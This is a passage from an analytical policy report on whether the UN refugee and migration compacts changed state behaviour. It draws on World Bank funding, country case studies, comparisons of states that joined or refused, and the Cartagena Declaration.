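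The World Bank programme ended in January 2024. That July, Jordan raised the yearly cost of a permit from 10 dinars (about $14) to more than 500 (about $700). Officials still issued 17,801 permits in the first three months of 2025, a pace of about 71,000 a year. The reform followed the offer of money, matched its conditions and became much less generous once the payments stopped, as one would expect if the money had caused it.

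### How the World Bank pays for refugee reforms

Even when letting refugees work would save money overall, a host government may have good reason to refuse. Dempster and Ginn (2026), in *The World Bank's Window for Host Communities and Refugees*, attribute this to a lack of trust between host governments and donors. Suppose donors spend $100 million a year on refugees who may not work. If the government let them work, donors would need to spend only $30 million, but the government would have to pay $20 million for schools and clinics. Donors could give the government half of the $70 million they saved, and both sides would be better off. But donors could instead spend all of the savings in another country, and the government would be $20 million worse off and have granted refugees rights that are hard to take back. A government that expects this will keep its restrictions on refugees' work.

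A voluntary pledge does little to reassure a host country, because the donor can drop it. Money that a lender has set aside for several years is more convincing. Dempster and Ginn note that neither the New York Declaration nor the refugee compact came with any financial commitment, and that the World Bank was among the first to offer one.

The World Bank did so through a fund it calls a window, within the International Development Association, its arm for the poorest countries. The window opened in July 2017, seventeen months before the vote on the compact. Over its first three cycles it committed $5.5 billion to 100 projects in 21 countries, 19 of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Another $2.4 billion is available from 2025 to 2028. Countries at high risk of being unable to pay their debts have received grants, and others have received half their funding as grants and half as cheap loans. Each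 country can receive up to $500 million per cycle, according to the World Bank's *10 things to know about the window for host communities and refugees* (2022).

The World Bank's *IDA18 Regional Sub-Window for Refugees & Host Communities* lists three conditions for a country that already qualifies for the association's support:

- it hosts at least 25,000 refugees, or refugees make up at least 0.1 per cent of its population;
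- it has an adequate framework for protecting refugees;
- it has a plan or strategy for longer-term solutions that help both refugees and the communities around them.

These conditions are easier to meet than they seem. The World Bank assesses refugee protection with advice from UNHCR, and Dempster and Ginn found that in practice the test mostly concerns refugees' physical safety and whether the government sends them back to danger. A country that confines refugees to camps can still pass. The strategy is a short document, and a country that has qualified stays eligible. Only some projects, such as one in Ethiopia, tie payments to results.

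In its 2022 to 2025 cycle, the World Bank also promised that at least 60 per cent of eligible countries would carry out significant policy reforms. It reported that 12 of 17 had done so, including Ethiopia, Kenya and Mauritania. But the bank made this assessment itself, and one of Dempster and Ginn's interviewees compared its policy reviews to "marking its own homework". The bank dropped the target in 2025 as part of a wider effort to simplify its reporting.

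Dempster and Ginn still regard the window as one of the most promising ways to get refugees into jobs and public services. They also found that the most restrictive countries had received the most money per refugee. Bangladesh, which severely limits what Rohingya refugees can do, received $1.08 billion, more than any country except Uganda. The World Bank's country managers have little reason to press such governments to change, because the window supplies only 4 per cent of the association's money in eligible countries.

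### Ethiopia

Ethiopia made its main promises to refugees in September 2016, at a summit in New York the day after governments adopted the New York Declaration. It promised work permits, more school places and permission for more refugees to live outside camps. Donors backed them with a $500 million jobs package, meant to build two industrial parks employing 100,000 people, 30 per cent of them refugees. In mid-2018 the World Bank approved a programme that tied payments to work permits for refugees, with 83 per cent of the money coming from the Bank's financing window for refugees.

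Ethiopia's parliament passed the new refugee law in January 2019, a month after the vote on the compact. Its text gives refugees the right to work on the most favourable terms Ethiopia grants other foreigners. The compact cannot have started this reform, since the promises and the money were already in place. The negotiations on the compact may have encouraged the government to finish the reform, because UN agencies were trying out the response framework in Ethiopia, among other countries.

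The government took another five years to issue a directive on how refugees could use the right to work. UNHCR's indicator report describes a Somali refugee in the Kebribeyah camp, Yasin Mohamed, who could not get a business licence, open a bank account or have electricity connected because he had no identity card. He received a digital card in October 2024, under the 2019 law and a 2023 law on digital identity. He then opened a shop with about $140 from his father and expanded it with a loan of about $700.

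The compact is more likely to have influenced the directive than the law. UNHCR links the directive to pledges Ethiopia made at the 2023 refugee forum. UNHCR also credits a national survey of refugees' living conditions with giving officials the evidence they needed. The forum may have given the government a reason to act by a certain date, but the unfinished law and the World Bank programme were also reasons to act.

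Ethiopia has also moved 64 refugee schools, with about 167,000 pupils, into the national system, according to UNHCR's stocktaking report. These pupils already had schools, so the transfer should not be counted as 167,000 new places. Education authorities are now responsible for the schools, which could give pupils more security if foreign aid falls. The World Bank's window provided Ethiopia with $672 million in its first three cycles, for these and other purposes.

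### Kenya

Kenya's record before 2018 was mixed. In 2016 the government announced it would close Dadaab, then one of the largest refugee camps in the world, and the High Court blocked the plan the following year. But the government also opened a settlement at Kalobeyei, near the Kakuma camp, where refugees and local people were to share markets, schools and clinics. Parliament passed a new refugee bill in 2017, but the president declined to sign it.

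In March 2021 the government again threatened to close the camps. In November the president signed the Refugees Act, which lets refugees take jobs or start businesses if the authorities recognise their qualifications. An older law had let them work only on the same terms as other foreigners. The government can still require refugees to live in designated areas, so those with a right to work may need permission to leave these areas for a job.

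Kenya's government launched the Shirika Plan in March 2025 to turn Dadaab and Kakuma into ordinary municipalities, where public services would replace those run by aid agencies. The plan applies the idea tried at Kalobeyei to the big camps. Most of the work is still to come. UNHCR reports that 72,000 refugees have joined the national health insurance fund, fewer than one in ten of the country's refugees and asylum seekers. Some refugees in Nairobi had already belonged to the fund's predecessor.

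Dempster and Ginn credit the World Bank with supporting the new act. Kenya joined the Bank's funding window after the first countries, in the cycle that began in July 2020, so the money came before the law. But parliament had passed a similar bill before Kenya was eligible for the money and before governments approved the compact. The idea for the law therefore predates both, though the money and the compact may have helped to overcome the president's earlier objections. The compact played a more visible part in the Shirika Plan, which UNHCR promotes at refugee meetings as a model for other countries. The compact gave Kenya an audience of possible donors, but the plan depends on their funding.

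### Mauritania

The clearest change in services took place at Mbera, a camp in south-eastern Mauritania that opened in 2012 for refugees from Mali. Mauritania transferred the camp's health services to its health ministry with $20 million from the World Bank. UNHCR reports that the average cost of a consultation then fell from $47 to $9.

This appears to be the cost of providing a consultation, not the fee a patient pays. If the care stayed as good, a saving of $38 per consultation would recover the $20 million after about 530,000 consultations. UNHCR's summary does not compare the quality of care before and after. A ministry clinic may be cheaper because it avoids the cost of a separate system, or because it employs fewer staff and stocks fewer medicines. Dempster and Ginn think national services probably cost less than parallel ones but know of no strong evidence for this, so the Mauritanian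 figures are worth checking in detail.

Refugees at Mbera could already see a doctor before the handover, so their gain was a place in the public healthcare system. Mauritania is also turning camp schools into government schools and connecting the camp to the national electricity grid. Since the 2021–22 school year, UNHCR and the education ministry have worked to enrol refugees living in towns in ordinary primary schools.

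UNHCR does not say when the clinics were transferred or what the government had planned before 2018, so the order of events is less useful as evidence here than in Ethiopia or Kenya. Mauritania was among the first countries to qualify for the window, which opened before the vote. Another World Bank project there, to improve towns and cities, was originally for Mauritanians alone, but the Bank later extended it to refugees, with 30 per cent of the finance from the window. Without that money, the government would probably have had little reason to pay for services in a remote camp.

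### How much of the change belongs to the compact

The response framework is the most direct link between the refugee compact and these reforms. From 2016, UN agencies and governments tested it in more than a dozen countries, and the compact then incorporated it. Dempster and Ginn count it among several 2016 agreements that combined help for refugees with help for local people. In their view, such agreements worked only where donors coordinated well and provided money at the start, which seldom happened.

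UNHCR's lists of reforming countries offer a rough way to separate the effect of money from that of the compact. UNHCR names 11 countries that made progress in bringing refugees into national schools. Nine qualify for the World Bank's refugee window or its related fund for middle-income countries, while Malawi and Tanzania do not. UNHCR also names ten places that have improved laws or policies on jobs and social protection. Only five of these qualify for either fund. The other five are Chile, Guatemala, Norway, Scotland and Zimbabwe.

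The comparison suggests that money matters more for schools, which are expensive to run, than for legal rights, which cost governments little to grant. It can't establish this, because the funds go to countries with many refugees, where there is more to reform and UNHCR watches more closely. Still, some governments changed their policies without this money. The compact itself, domestic politics, or both may explain those changes.

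The Asylum Capacity Support Group, which coordinates pledges to improve asylum systems, reports that 31 of its 135 pledges have been fulfilled. Some pledges follow decisions that states had already made, and the compact can easily get credit for those decisions. At the December 2025 review, for example, Egypt made a new pledge to set up a national asylum system under a law it had passed in 2024. The pledge may still help Egypt get advice and money.

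Poorer countries had also been opening up to refugees long before 2018. *Forced Displacement and Asylum Policy in the Developing World* (Blair, Grossman and Weinstein, 2021) covers 229 displacement laws passed between 1952 and 2017 in 92 countries in Africa, the Middle East and South Asia. It codes each law on 54 points covering entry, services, work and property, freedom of movement, and citizenship and political rights. The laws became more liberal over time, although progress was slower on work and political rights than on entry and movement, according to the Joint Data Center's summary of the article.

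Blair and colleagues found that governments mostly changed their refugee laws when an intense civil war broke out nearby. They were more likely to liberalise when their leaders' ethnic group faced exclusion across the border. Ethiopia's reforms fit the first finding, since South Sudan's civil war had driven hundreds of thousands of people into Ethiopia from late 2013. If the older trend had continued, governments would therefore have passed some new refugee laws after 2018 even without a compact.

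The study found no general evidence that governments liberalise in exchange for aid, although by its account some have. This is a reason not to assume that the World Bank caused every change that the compact did not. But the data end in 2017, the year the window opened, and most earlier aid came without conditions about refugee law, so the study tests an older kind of aid. According to UNHCR's *Refugee and asylum policies*, the dataset now covers 193 countries up to 2022. Researchers could therefore check whether laws changed faster after 2018, and whether they did so mainly in countries that received money from the window.

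### The right to work and actual jobs

UNHCR tracks refugees' rights in 96 countries that host about 33 million of them. The share of these refugees with full legal access to work rose from 56 per cent in 2022 to 62 per cent by mid-2025. UNHCR attributes part of the rise to the growing number of refugees in rich countries, where the law is often more favourable, so not all of it reflects new laws.

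Practice has not kept up with the law. In mid-2025, about 62 per cent of refugees had unrestricted legal access to formal jobs, but only about 47 per cent had it in practice, roughly the same as in 2023. The gap is equivalent to about five million people. These figures measure access to jobs, not the number of refugees employed. They also rest on the judgement of UNHCR staff, because few countries record refugees separately in their employment statistics.

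Many of the obstacles are administrative. A refugee may wait months for an identity document or need a permit that costs more than the job's wages can cover. Banks may refuse a refugee card, and employers may not recognise a foreign diploma. Women often have to look after children or face danger on the way to work. A new law won't remove these problems unless officials change their procedures and someone funds the changes. Where jobs are scarce, even a refugee with every document may find only casual work, as many Syrians in Jordan did.

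Freedom of movement has become more restricted. The share of refugees legally allowed to move freely fell from 72 per cent in 2022 to 67 per cent in 2024, while the share with no such right rose from 20 to 29 per cent. This weakens the progress on work, because many camps are far from towns with jobs. In a separate assessment of conditions in 2021, none of the window's recipient countries that Dempster and Ginn scored received the top mark for work rights in practice.

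Schools show a similar gap. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of countries that gave refugees the same access to secondary school as citizens rose from 53 to 56 per cent, while the share for primary school stayed at 61 per cent. In the 48 countries with data, the share of school-age refugees attending national schools barely changed, from 48 per cent in 2022 to 49 per cent in 2024. Some of the others attend separate refugee schools, and some may be in national schools that do not record them as refugees.

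Money is part of the explanation. UNHCR estimates that low-income countries would need an extra $310 million a year to include all refugees in primary and secondary schools and $250 million to include them in national health systems. Together that is about 70 per cent of what the World Bank's window can spend in an average year, but the window also has to pay for roads, water, jobs and everything else its projects cover.

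### Governments that changed course

A country can take a leading part in the refugee compact and still expel refugees. Pakistan helped convene the first refugee forum in 2019. In October 2023, two months before the second, it ordered foreigners without papers to leave, and hundreds of thousands of Afghans went back to Afghanistan within months. In 2025 it extended the policy to Afghans with refugee registration cards. Iran forced or pressed more than a million Afghans to leave that year.

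Pakistan's pledges did not prevent this. UNHCR's stocktaking report lists the country as a success because 56,000 refugee children attend schools in its refugee villages. Donors also had little leverage. Pakistan had received less per refugee from the World Bank's funding window than any other recipient, and it later turned down further money. Iran hosted millions of Afghans with little outside aid that donors could withdraw.

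Such returns can count as progress under the compact's official indicators. One indicator is the number of refugees who return to their country of origin, which reached 1.6 million in 2024 and 2 million in the first half of 2025. The compact calls for returns in safety and dignity, but the indicator counts families that left under threat along with those that chose to go home. UNHCR acknowledges that some returns were premature and that conditions in host countries drove people out. Many of the Afghans whom Pakistan and Iran expelled had never held refugee status, so the indicator may not count them.

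Other governments tightened their rules without expelling people on this scale. Ethiopia, which also helped to convene the 2019 forum, stopped automatically recognising all Eritreans as refugees about a month later, although its new law was only a year old. Jordan, a convener in 2023, raised the price of work permits seven months after that forum. Both governments kept their seats at later meetings, and the compact has no procedure for asking a convener to explain such a change.

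## Migration policy in states that joined and states that refused

Almost every government backed the refugee compact, but 17 voted against the migration compact or abstained. These 17 states are a rough comparison group. If the migration compact changed what states do, the states that joined should have diverged from them since 2018 on matters such as detention, work visas and deaths at borders.

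### How the refusers left

The United States pulled out of the migration compact in December 2017, before there was a draft to negotiate. The other 192 UN members agreed on the final text on 13 July 2018. According to Migration Policy Institute's *Global Compact Lays the Groundwork for International Cooperation on Migration*, even governments that were deeply sceptical about migration, including those of Australia, Hungary and Poland, accepted that they needed help from the countries migrants come from or pass through. Hungary announced on 18 July that it would not sign.

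Austria said in early October that it was reconsidering the migration compact, and withdrew on 31 October. *Communication Breakdown in Austria* (Wegschaider, 2018) describes the preceding weeks of attacks on the compact by far-right groups and the Freedom Party, then the junior partner in Austria's government. Bulgaria, Czechia, Poland, Israel, Australia and Italy withdrew their support in November. The text had been final since July, so changes to it cannot explain why these governments changed their minds.

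The United Nations' *General Assembly Endorses First-Ever Global Compact on Migration* summarises the reasons that several refusing states gave the General Assembly. Poland said that some objectives, such as the detention standards, would be difficult to carry out. Czechia complained that the text did not separate legal from illegal migration. Chile objected that it promoted the entry of vulnerable people who were neither refugees nor asylum seekers, and Bulgaria said that easier visas might weaken control. Singapore pointed to its small size and dense population. Most of these objections concern particular policies, and some rest on a fair reading of the text.

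In Belgium the dispute broke up a government that supported the compact. Prime Minister Charles Michel announced in September that Belgium would back it. The New Flemish Alliance, the largest party in his coalition, came out against it in late October. Rihoux, Vandeleene and colleagues, in *Belgium*, explain this as an attempt to win back voters after disappointing local elections on 14 October. Michel turned to parliament, which voted 106 to 36 for the compact on 5 December, according to Brussels Express' *Belgian Government down*. The Alliance's ministers resigned four days later, leaving the coalition with 52 of parliament's 150 seats, down from 83.

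Michel tried to carry on with a minority government but resigned on 18 December. DW's *Belgian Prime Minister Charles Michel resigns* (2018) reported that he had lost a confidence vote, while Rihoux and colleagues write that he resigned before the vote. Belgium voted for the compact the next day. Quarrels over migration had threatened the coalition all year, so it might have collapsed even without the compact. Still, this is the most serious consequence any government is known to have faced over the compact, which Michel supported.

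### The sovereignty argument and the lawyers' answer

Austria's chancellor, Sebastian Kurz, spoke of "a danger to our national sovereignty", and Poland's government wanted stronger guarantees of its right to decide whom to admit. Capone (2020), in *The alleged tension between the Global Compact … and state sovereignty*, quotes both and uses the lawyer Nico Schrijver's criteria for sovereignty to test whether the compact threatens it. Capone argues that the compact does not aim to restrain sovereignty and only reminds states of commitments they have already accepted, regionally or globally.

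This answers the charge that the compact took powers away in 2018. It is less convincing against a worry about the future. The American delegate told the General Assembly that supporters knew they could not get a binding treaty and meant to use the compact to build customary law over the long term. Austria went further, declaring that no national or international court should use the compact to clarify the law, and that nobody should treat it as *opinio juris*, the belief among states that the law requires a practice. The worry had some basis, since Guild and Wieland, who favour the compact, argue that it can influence how courts read existing treaties.

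But a government could guard against new legal obligations without withdrawing from the compact. Denmark, speaking also for Iceland, Lithuania, Malta and the Netherlands, told the UN General Assembly that the compact created no new legal obligations and did not develop customary law. All five voted in favour. Poland also said that the compact created no obligations for it and would not form customary or soft law, but it voted against. Since governments with the same legal view voted in opposite ways, the legal argument cannot explain much of the split. Disagreement with the compact's policies and domestic political pressure explain it better.

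Capone's defence also creates a problem for the compact's supporters. If the compact only repeats existing duties, it does not reduce states' sovereignty, but a state that already meets those duties has nothing to change.

### How the campaign against the text spread

The most detailed study of the campaign covers Germany. *From the fringes into mainstream politics* (2022) follows posts on YouTube, Twitter and news sites from July to December 2018, including 506,079 tweets from 43,579 accounts, roughly 60 per cent of Twitter traffic on the subject.

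Before mid-September hardly anyone in Germany was discussing the compact. In May a senior politician of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) had turned down a trip to New York to learn about it, seeing "no use" in going. On 16 September Martin Sellner, an Austrian leader of the small extremist Identitarian movement, posted a video calling the compact a "death sentence for the nation state". He also launched a petition and a website, and offered stickers to download. Within a day the campaign's account was the most retweeted in the network.

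Local AfD activists and far-right news sites passed the material on. By early October the AfD had its own campaign, with the same slogan, much the same arguments and a nearly identical web address. It did not mention the Identitarians, with whom the party had promised in 2016 not to cooperate. The study calls this laundering, because the material had passed through so many intermediaries that the party could present it as its own. In November the AfD submitted a petition to parliament, which more than 100,000 people signed within weeks, and the national press took up the story.

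The 100 most active accounts, 0.27 per cent of the total, produced 21 per cent of the interactions. A disproportionate share is expected, since the researchers picked these accounts for being the most active. A bot-detection tool flagged about 6 per cent of all accounts as automated, and these sent 3.4 per cent of the tweets, so most of the campaign was probably the work of real people.

The order of events is consistent with activists having pushed the AfD to act, but does not prove it. One AfD leader had tweeted against the compact two days before Sellner's video. The best evidence on how the campaign spread also comes from Germany, which voted for the compact anyway.

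The evidence from countries that did withdraw is thinner. Politico reporters Cerulus and Schaart, in *How the UN migration pact got trolled*, cite researchers who found that online activity surged in Austria and Italy before those governments changed course. But Austria's withdrawal also increased online activity. *Too little too late*, published by the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, reports that the number of tweets about the compact rose eightfold after Austria's announcement. Online campaigners may have persuaded the Austrian government to withdraw, or its far-right ministers may have already wanted to leave and found the campaign useful. Rone and Fielitz (2023), in *‘Stop the Pact’!*, compare Austria, Belgium, Germany and Italy, whose governments differed in make-up, to separate the campaign's influence from that of the parties in power.

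Supporters were also slow to defend the compact, which had seemed too weak to need defending but proved easy to attack. Mainstream politicians and established media at first ignored the issue, according to *Post-Truth Politics, Digital Media, and the Politicization of the Global Compact*. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung found no visible corrections of false claims online until November, after Austria had withdrawn.

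### Detention

In the EU, the compact's Objective 13, a promise to detain migrants only as a last resort, added little to existing law. Since 2008, an EU directive on returns has allowed states to detain people awaiting deportation only where milder measures would not work, for as short a time as possible and for 18 months at most. The directive binds Germany, Spain and Portugal, which joined the compact, and Poland, Hungary and Czechia, which voted against it.

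Hungary made the clearest change in detention among these six countries. For years its government had kept asylum seekers in fenced "transit zones" on the Serbian border and denied that this was detention. In May 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it was unlawful detention. Hungary closed the zones within days, but then required most people to begin their asylum claims at an embassy abroad. A court applying binding law thus led a state that had rejected the compact to end a practice the compact opposes.

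In 2024 Germany raised the maximum length of one form of custody before deportation from 10 to 28 days. This does not necessarily violate the compact's Objective 13, which sets no number of days, but joining the compact did not keep German policy from getting stricter. Spain limits detention before deportation to 60 days, far below the EU maximum, but the law that sets this limit is older than the compact.

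Poland voted against the compact partly over detention standards, but by 2026 it had adopted some of the compact's language. At that year's review forum it supported "non-custodial alternatives to detention, especially for children" (Dimovitz 2026, *Check against delivery*). This might be a sign that the standard has spread beyond the states that joined. But a statement in a speech is the weakest kind of evidence, and an analyst would need the number of children in Polish detention centres to know whether anything had changed.

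Outside the EU, the compact could in principle matter more because fewer binding rules apply. Bosnia and Herzegovina takes part in the compact's reviews and has promised a voluntary review of its own record. Dimovitz reports that 115 children passed through the country's only immigration detention centre between 2018 and 2024, and that visiting monitors repeatedly found poor conditions and no meaningful legal aid there.

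Governments count detained migrants in different ways, so a table of totals would be misleading. A better test would be to track one measure, such as average days in detention, in each country from well before 2018.

### Regular routes for work

Under Objective 5 states promised more, and more flexible, legal routes. Countries on both sides of the vote have opened them:

| | Vote in 2018 | Policy on foreign workers |
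|---|---|---|
| Germany | For | New law on skilled workers in force from March 2020 |
| Spain | For | Easier permits for jobs with shortages from 2022 |
| Portugal | For | Visa for job seekers from 2022; main route to legal status for people already working closed in 2024 |
| Poland | Against | Already one of the largest hosts of labour migrants |
| Hungary | Against | New guest-worker permit from 2024, under a yearly cap |
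| Czechia | Against | New recruitment programmes from September 2019 |

The description of Poland comes from its delegate, who gave it to the General Assembly when explaining Poland's vote against the compact. Poland needed workers and had for years let employers hire Ukrainians and other neighbours through a simple procedure. Hungary's government campaigned against immigration while admitting guest workers from Asia. The need for labour explains both policies, and probably most of what the states that joined did.

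Germany's skilled immigration law would almost certainly have passed without the compact. The governing parties agreed on its outline in October 2018, after years of complaints from employers about a lack of skilled staff. The law could easily be mistaken for an effect of the compact, because the cabinet approved the bill on 19 December, the day the General Assembly endorsed the compact.

The EU's yearly figures on first residence permits for work would allow a firmer test. The test would have to treat Ukrainians separately, because from 2022 most of those fleeing the war received temporary protection, which let them work without a work permit. It would also have to distinguish between kinds of permit, since a seasonal worker who has to leave after nine months has gained less than an engineer who can bring a family and settle.

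### Deaths and violence at borders

Under Objective 8, states promised to save lives and prevent migrant deaths. IOM's Missing Migrants Project recorded nearly 8,000 deaths and disappearances in 2025 and more than 82,000 since 2014, according to Global Observatory's *Governing Migration beyond Washington* (2026). The 2025 count was above the average of just under 7,000 a year but below the 2024 count of about 9,000. These are minimum figures, since boats can sink without anyone knowing. Better recording can also raise the count and make a route seem deadlier.

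The worldwide total of migrant deaths cannot show whether the compact saved lives, because wars, smugglers' methods and weather also affect it. Comparing countries hardly helps, because the differences in deaths between them come from geography, not from how they voted in 2018. Few people die on the borders of Czechia and Germany, which are surrounded by other European countries. Many die trying to reach Spain on the long Atlantic crossing from West Africa.

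Border guards' behavior is a better thing to compare, because governments control it. Dimovitz, who works for the Border Violence Monitoring Network, which documents abuse and campaigns against it, compared what governments told the 2026 forum with records of what their officers do. Many of these records concern pushbacks, in which guards force people back across a border without considering whether they need protection.

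Croatia voted for the compact and told the forum that it fully respects the right to seek asylum. Monitors recorded nearly 30,000 pushbacks from Croatia to Bosnia between 2020 and 2022, and Human Rights Watch concluded in 2023 that violent pushbacks were standard procedure for Croatian border police. Greece, which also voted for the compact, described its policy as "firmly grounded in the protection of human life". The network holds 220 testimonies about pushbacks from Greece, including one from March 2023 about a pushback in which two people died. Poland voted against the compact. A Polish group counted 13,600 pushbacks to Belarus between January and November 2024, and more than 100 people have died at that border since 2021. In early 2025 Poland suspended the right to claim asylum there.

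These numbers do not show which country is worst, because different groups collected them in different years, and some count people while others count incidents. Dimovitz also chose governments whose conduct contradicts their words, so these cases are weak evidence about the average member of the compact. Still, they show that a state can support the compact, attend its forums and go on pushing people back for years.

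### What the comparison cannot show

The states that refused the compact were probably turning against migration already, so comparing them with the states that joined should make the compact look more effective than it was. Even so, the evidence on work routes and border violence shows no clear advantage for the states that joined, and the best-documented improvement in detention happened in a state that refused. This suggests that the compact had a small effect, at least in Europe.

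The comparison among EU members is weaker evidence for the rest of the world, because they share so much binding law that the compact had little room to make a difference. A country with few rules on recruitment agencies or detention might have changed more, but most such countries voted in favour, which leaves few refusers to compare them with. With only a handful of countries, unrelated events can also distort the comparison. From 2021 Belarus steered migrants towards Poland and Lithuania to put pressure on them, and both governments hardened their policies for reasons unrelated to their votes in 2018. Lithuania listed this "instrumentalization" of migrants among its concerns when it abstained on the forum's declaration in May 2026.

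The comparison would also miss any effect the compact had on both groups. If the compact made alternatives to detention normal across Europe, including in states that refused it, such as Poland, then joiners and refusers would look alike even though the compact had worked. Process tracing could detect such an effect by checking whether Polish officials took the idea from the compact or from EU law.

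### A binding pact and a rival declaration

The EU Pact on Migration and Asylum, which governments adopted in 2024, began to apply on 12 June 2026, both in states that had joined the compacts and in states that had refused. It speeds up procedures, adds grounds for dismissing an asylum claim without examining it, and puts more emphasis on return. Previously, a state generally had to show that an applicant had some link to another country, such as family or earlier residence, before sending the person there to seek protection. The revised rules relax this requirement.

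The EU pact also includes rules for sharing the burden between members. When EU governments wanted demanding commitments from one another, they wrote them into binding law, as Downs and colleagues' argument about deep agreements would predict. Hungary and Poland voted against the pact in 2024 but are still bound by it, whereas they had been able to leave the migration compact just by announcing it. The new law will also make any effect of the compact even harder to detect in later European figures.

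The Council of Europe, a separate body of 46 states that oversees the European Convention on Human Rights, moved in a similar direction. On 15 May 2026 its foreign ministers adopted a declaration in Chișinău that affirms an "undeniable sovereign right" to control the entry of foreigners. The ministers were also open to "return hubs", centres in other countries where governments would process asylum requests. Rights groups warned that governments could use the declaration to narrow protection, while governments said it restored a balance between elected leaders and judges. According to Global Observatory, both may be partly right.

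Like the compact, the Chișinău declaration is non-binding, but it may have more legal influence. Guild and Wieland's method for using a non-binding text to interpret a treaty requires agreement among the treaty's parties, which the compact lacked. All 46 parties to the European Convention on Human Rights support the declaration, including Germany, Spain and Portugal. The European Court of Human Rights is independent and may give it little weight. But if the method works, governments that want tighter migration control can now use it more easily than the compact's supporters could.

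### Plans, laws and rulings that cite the compact

Some governments say they are acting on the compact. Russia told the General Assembly in December 2018 that it had already begun, by approving an updated statement of its migration policy. But it had adopted that statement in October, before the vote, and a government that already has such a document loses nothing by presenting it as implementation. Two other cases are more promising.

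In August 2019 Portugal became one of the first countries to adopt a national plan to implement the compact. The plan carries the compact's name, so the link is clear, but the compact may not have changed Portugal's direction. Since 2007 Portuguese law had let many foreign workers obtain papers after they arrived, and parliament had made this easier in 2017. Portugal eased visas for people from other Portuguese-speaking countries in 2022 to carry out an agreement that those countries had signed the year before. In 2024 a new government closed the route to papers for people already working, and the plan did not prevent it. The compact probably helped Portuguese ministries organise their work and set deadlines, but older policy, labour shortages and a change of government better explain the larger changes.

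The other case is in the Horn of Africa, where the compact's trust fund has paid for a joint UN programme on migration, disasters and climate change that works with IGAD, the regional organisation. IGAD's governments have negotiated a protocol on free movement that would let people cross a border before, during or after a disaster. This is close to what states promised in the compact, and goes further than most of them have gone at home. But ministers endorsed the protocol in February 2020, before the programme began, and the EU had been paying for work on free movement in the region for some years. The African Union had adopted its own free-movement protocol in January 2018. The fund therefore did not produce the new rules, though it may be helping governments prepare for them.

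Neither case meets the standard for crediting the compact with a change in policy, because an older cause explains the timing at least as well in both. The compact may have made a real difference to administration, which is harder to see from outside.

Court rulings would be stronger evidence, and they are what Austria feared most. A limited search found no judgment that depended on the compact. Such rulings may well exist, since national courts publish in many languages and a judge may cite the text only in passing. But the compact mostly repeats existing human rights law, so few judges would need it to reach their result.

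### Brazil, the United States and the cost of leaving

A government can join or leave the migration compact by making a statement, and two large countries have done both. Brazil voted for it in 2018 under President Michel Temer. Jair Bolsonaro withdrew the country in January 2019, days after taking office, and Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva rejoined in January 2023. In the United States, Donald Trump's first administration rejected the compact, Joe Biden's endorsed its vision in 2021, and Trump's second has rejected it again.

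When a state reverses its position on the compact, its policies before and after can be compared without the differences of geography and law that separate one country from another. Brazil's reversal is more informative than that of the United States. If the compact had kept Brazil's policy generous, the policy should have become harsher after Bolsonaro withdrew from it. Yet Brazil kept its liberal migration law of 2017 and continued to admit Venezuelans, and in December 2019 it recognised about 21,000 of them as refugees in a single decision. Bolsonaro's hostility to Venezuela's government probably contributed to this. In the United States, border policy changed sharply with each president, but so did almost everything else, so the change can be explained without the compact.

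The United States did not attend the May 2026 review forum, and the State Department confirmed this in a statement on 11 May, three days after the forum closed. *US rejects UN migration forum declaration, State Department says* (Shakil and Psaledakis, 2026) reports that the department accused the UN of working to "advocate and facilitate replacement immigration" in the West. In a passage quoted by Fox News (2026), the department also refused to support any process that imposes standards on Americans "overtly or by stealth". It said that its goal was not to manage migration but to "foster remigration", a word that far-right activists use for sending immigrants home in large numbers. At the General Assembly nine days later, the American delegate said that "the era of mass migration is over", according to the United Nations.

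In 2018 the Identitarians' German website warned of "replacement migration". *How Identitarian Rhetoric Is Reshaping U.S. Migration Diplomacy* (Rojas Venzor, 2026) starts from the reappearance of such language in the American statement. The phrase comes from the title of a study that the UN's population office published in 2000, which calculated how many immigrants countries such as Japan and Italy would need to offset ageing. The compact, which governments negotiated more than fifteen years later, is not based on that study.

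One possible reading is that the text matters, because governments took the trouble to reject it. The American statement is good evidence for this, since the United States had already stayed away and could have kept quiet. Poland's 2018 complaint that the detention standards would be hard to meet is better evidence, because it suggests that a government expected joining to bring some pressure to comply. Dimovitz, although scathing about the forum, notes that even governments with bad records felt a need to cover their practices there.

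The other reading is that states can leave without consequence, so the compact restrains none of them. According to Global Observatory, the states that refused in 2018 suffered no significant harm, and open rejection may now win votes at home. The refusers have also kept taking part in the process. Poland, Italy and Slovakia joined 22 other EU members in a common statement on the 2026 declaration, published by the EEAS in March, then voted against the declaration in May.

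The second reading fits more of the evidence. A government can reject a text because it is a useful symbol, whether or not the text would have changed anything the government did, and Croatia and Greece have found that staying in has had few consequences for them. Fear of the compact's future effects is the only motive for rejection that implies it has real force. Under customary law, a state that objects persistently while a rule is forming can escape being bound by it. VOA's *The United States Rejects Mass Migration*, an editorial that presents the government's position, states that the United States has "persistently objected" to the UN's efforts. If American lawyers chose that phrase for its legal meaning, they were guarding against what the compact might become.

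## Non-binding instruments that did change practice, and what they had

Although the compacts have a thin record, four other instruments without treaty force have led to new laws or to the removal of dangerous material: a declaration on refugees in Latin America, a set of principles on people displaced inside their own countries, a body that sets standards against money laundering, and a series of summits on nuclear security. In each case, we can trace roughly how the instrument had its effect and where that effect stopped.

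### The Cartagena Declaration

In November 1984, during Central America's civil wars, officials and legal experts from ten Latin American countries met in Cartagena, Colombia. Many Salvadorans and Guatemalans were fleeing fighting that did not single them out for persecution, so the 1951 Refugee Convention did not clearly protect them. The *Cartagena Declaration on Refugees* (1984) therefore recommended a wider definition of a refugee for the region, citing a 1969 African treaty as a precedent. The wider definition adds people whose lives, safety or freedom are threatened by general violence, foreign aggression, internal conflict, massive violations of human rights, or other events that seriously disturb public order.

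The declaration gave governments a sentence they could copy into a statute. Fifteen countries in the region have put the wider definition into national law, according to Caracas Chronicles' *The Helping Clause of the 1984 Cartagena Declaration* (2019). Some copied only part of it. Brazil's 1997 refugee law, for example, uses only the clause on human rights violations.

Once the definition is in national law, refugees and judges can rely on it. Ecuador used it in a registration drive along its northern border in 2009 and 2010, and recognised more than 25,000 Colombians as refugees in about a year. In 2012 the president dropped the wider definition by decree, but the Constitutional Court restored it two years later. The court could hardly have done so if the definition had existed only in a regional declaration.

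There is good evidence that the declaration affected law, because its distinctive wording appears in the statutes of states that no treaty obliged to adopt it. The declaration is a more likely source than the African definition, since most of these states passed their laws years after 1984 and the region's governments have met every ten years since then to renew the declaration. Without the Cartagena meeting, some of them might have borrowed the African definition.

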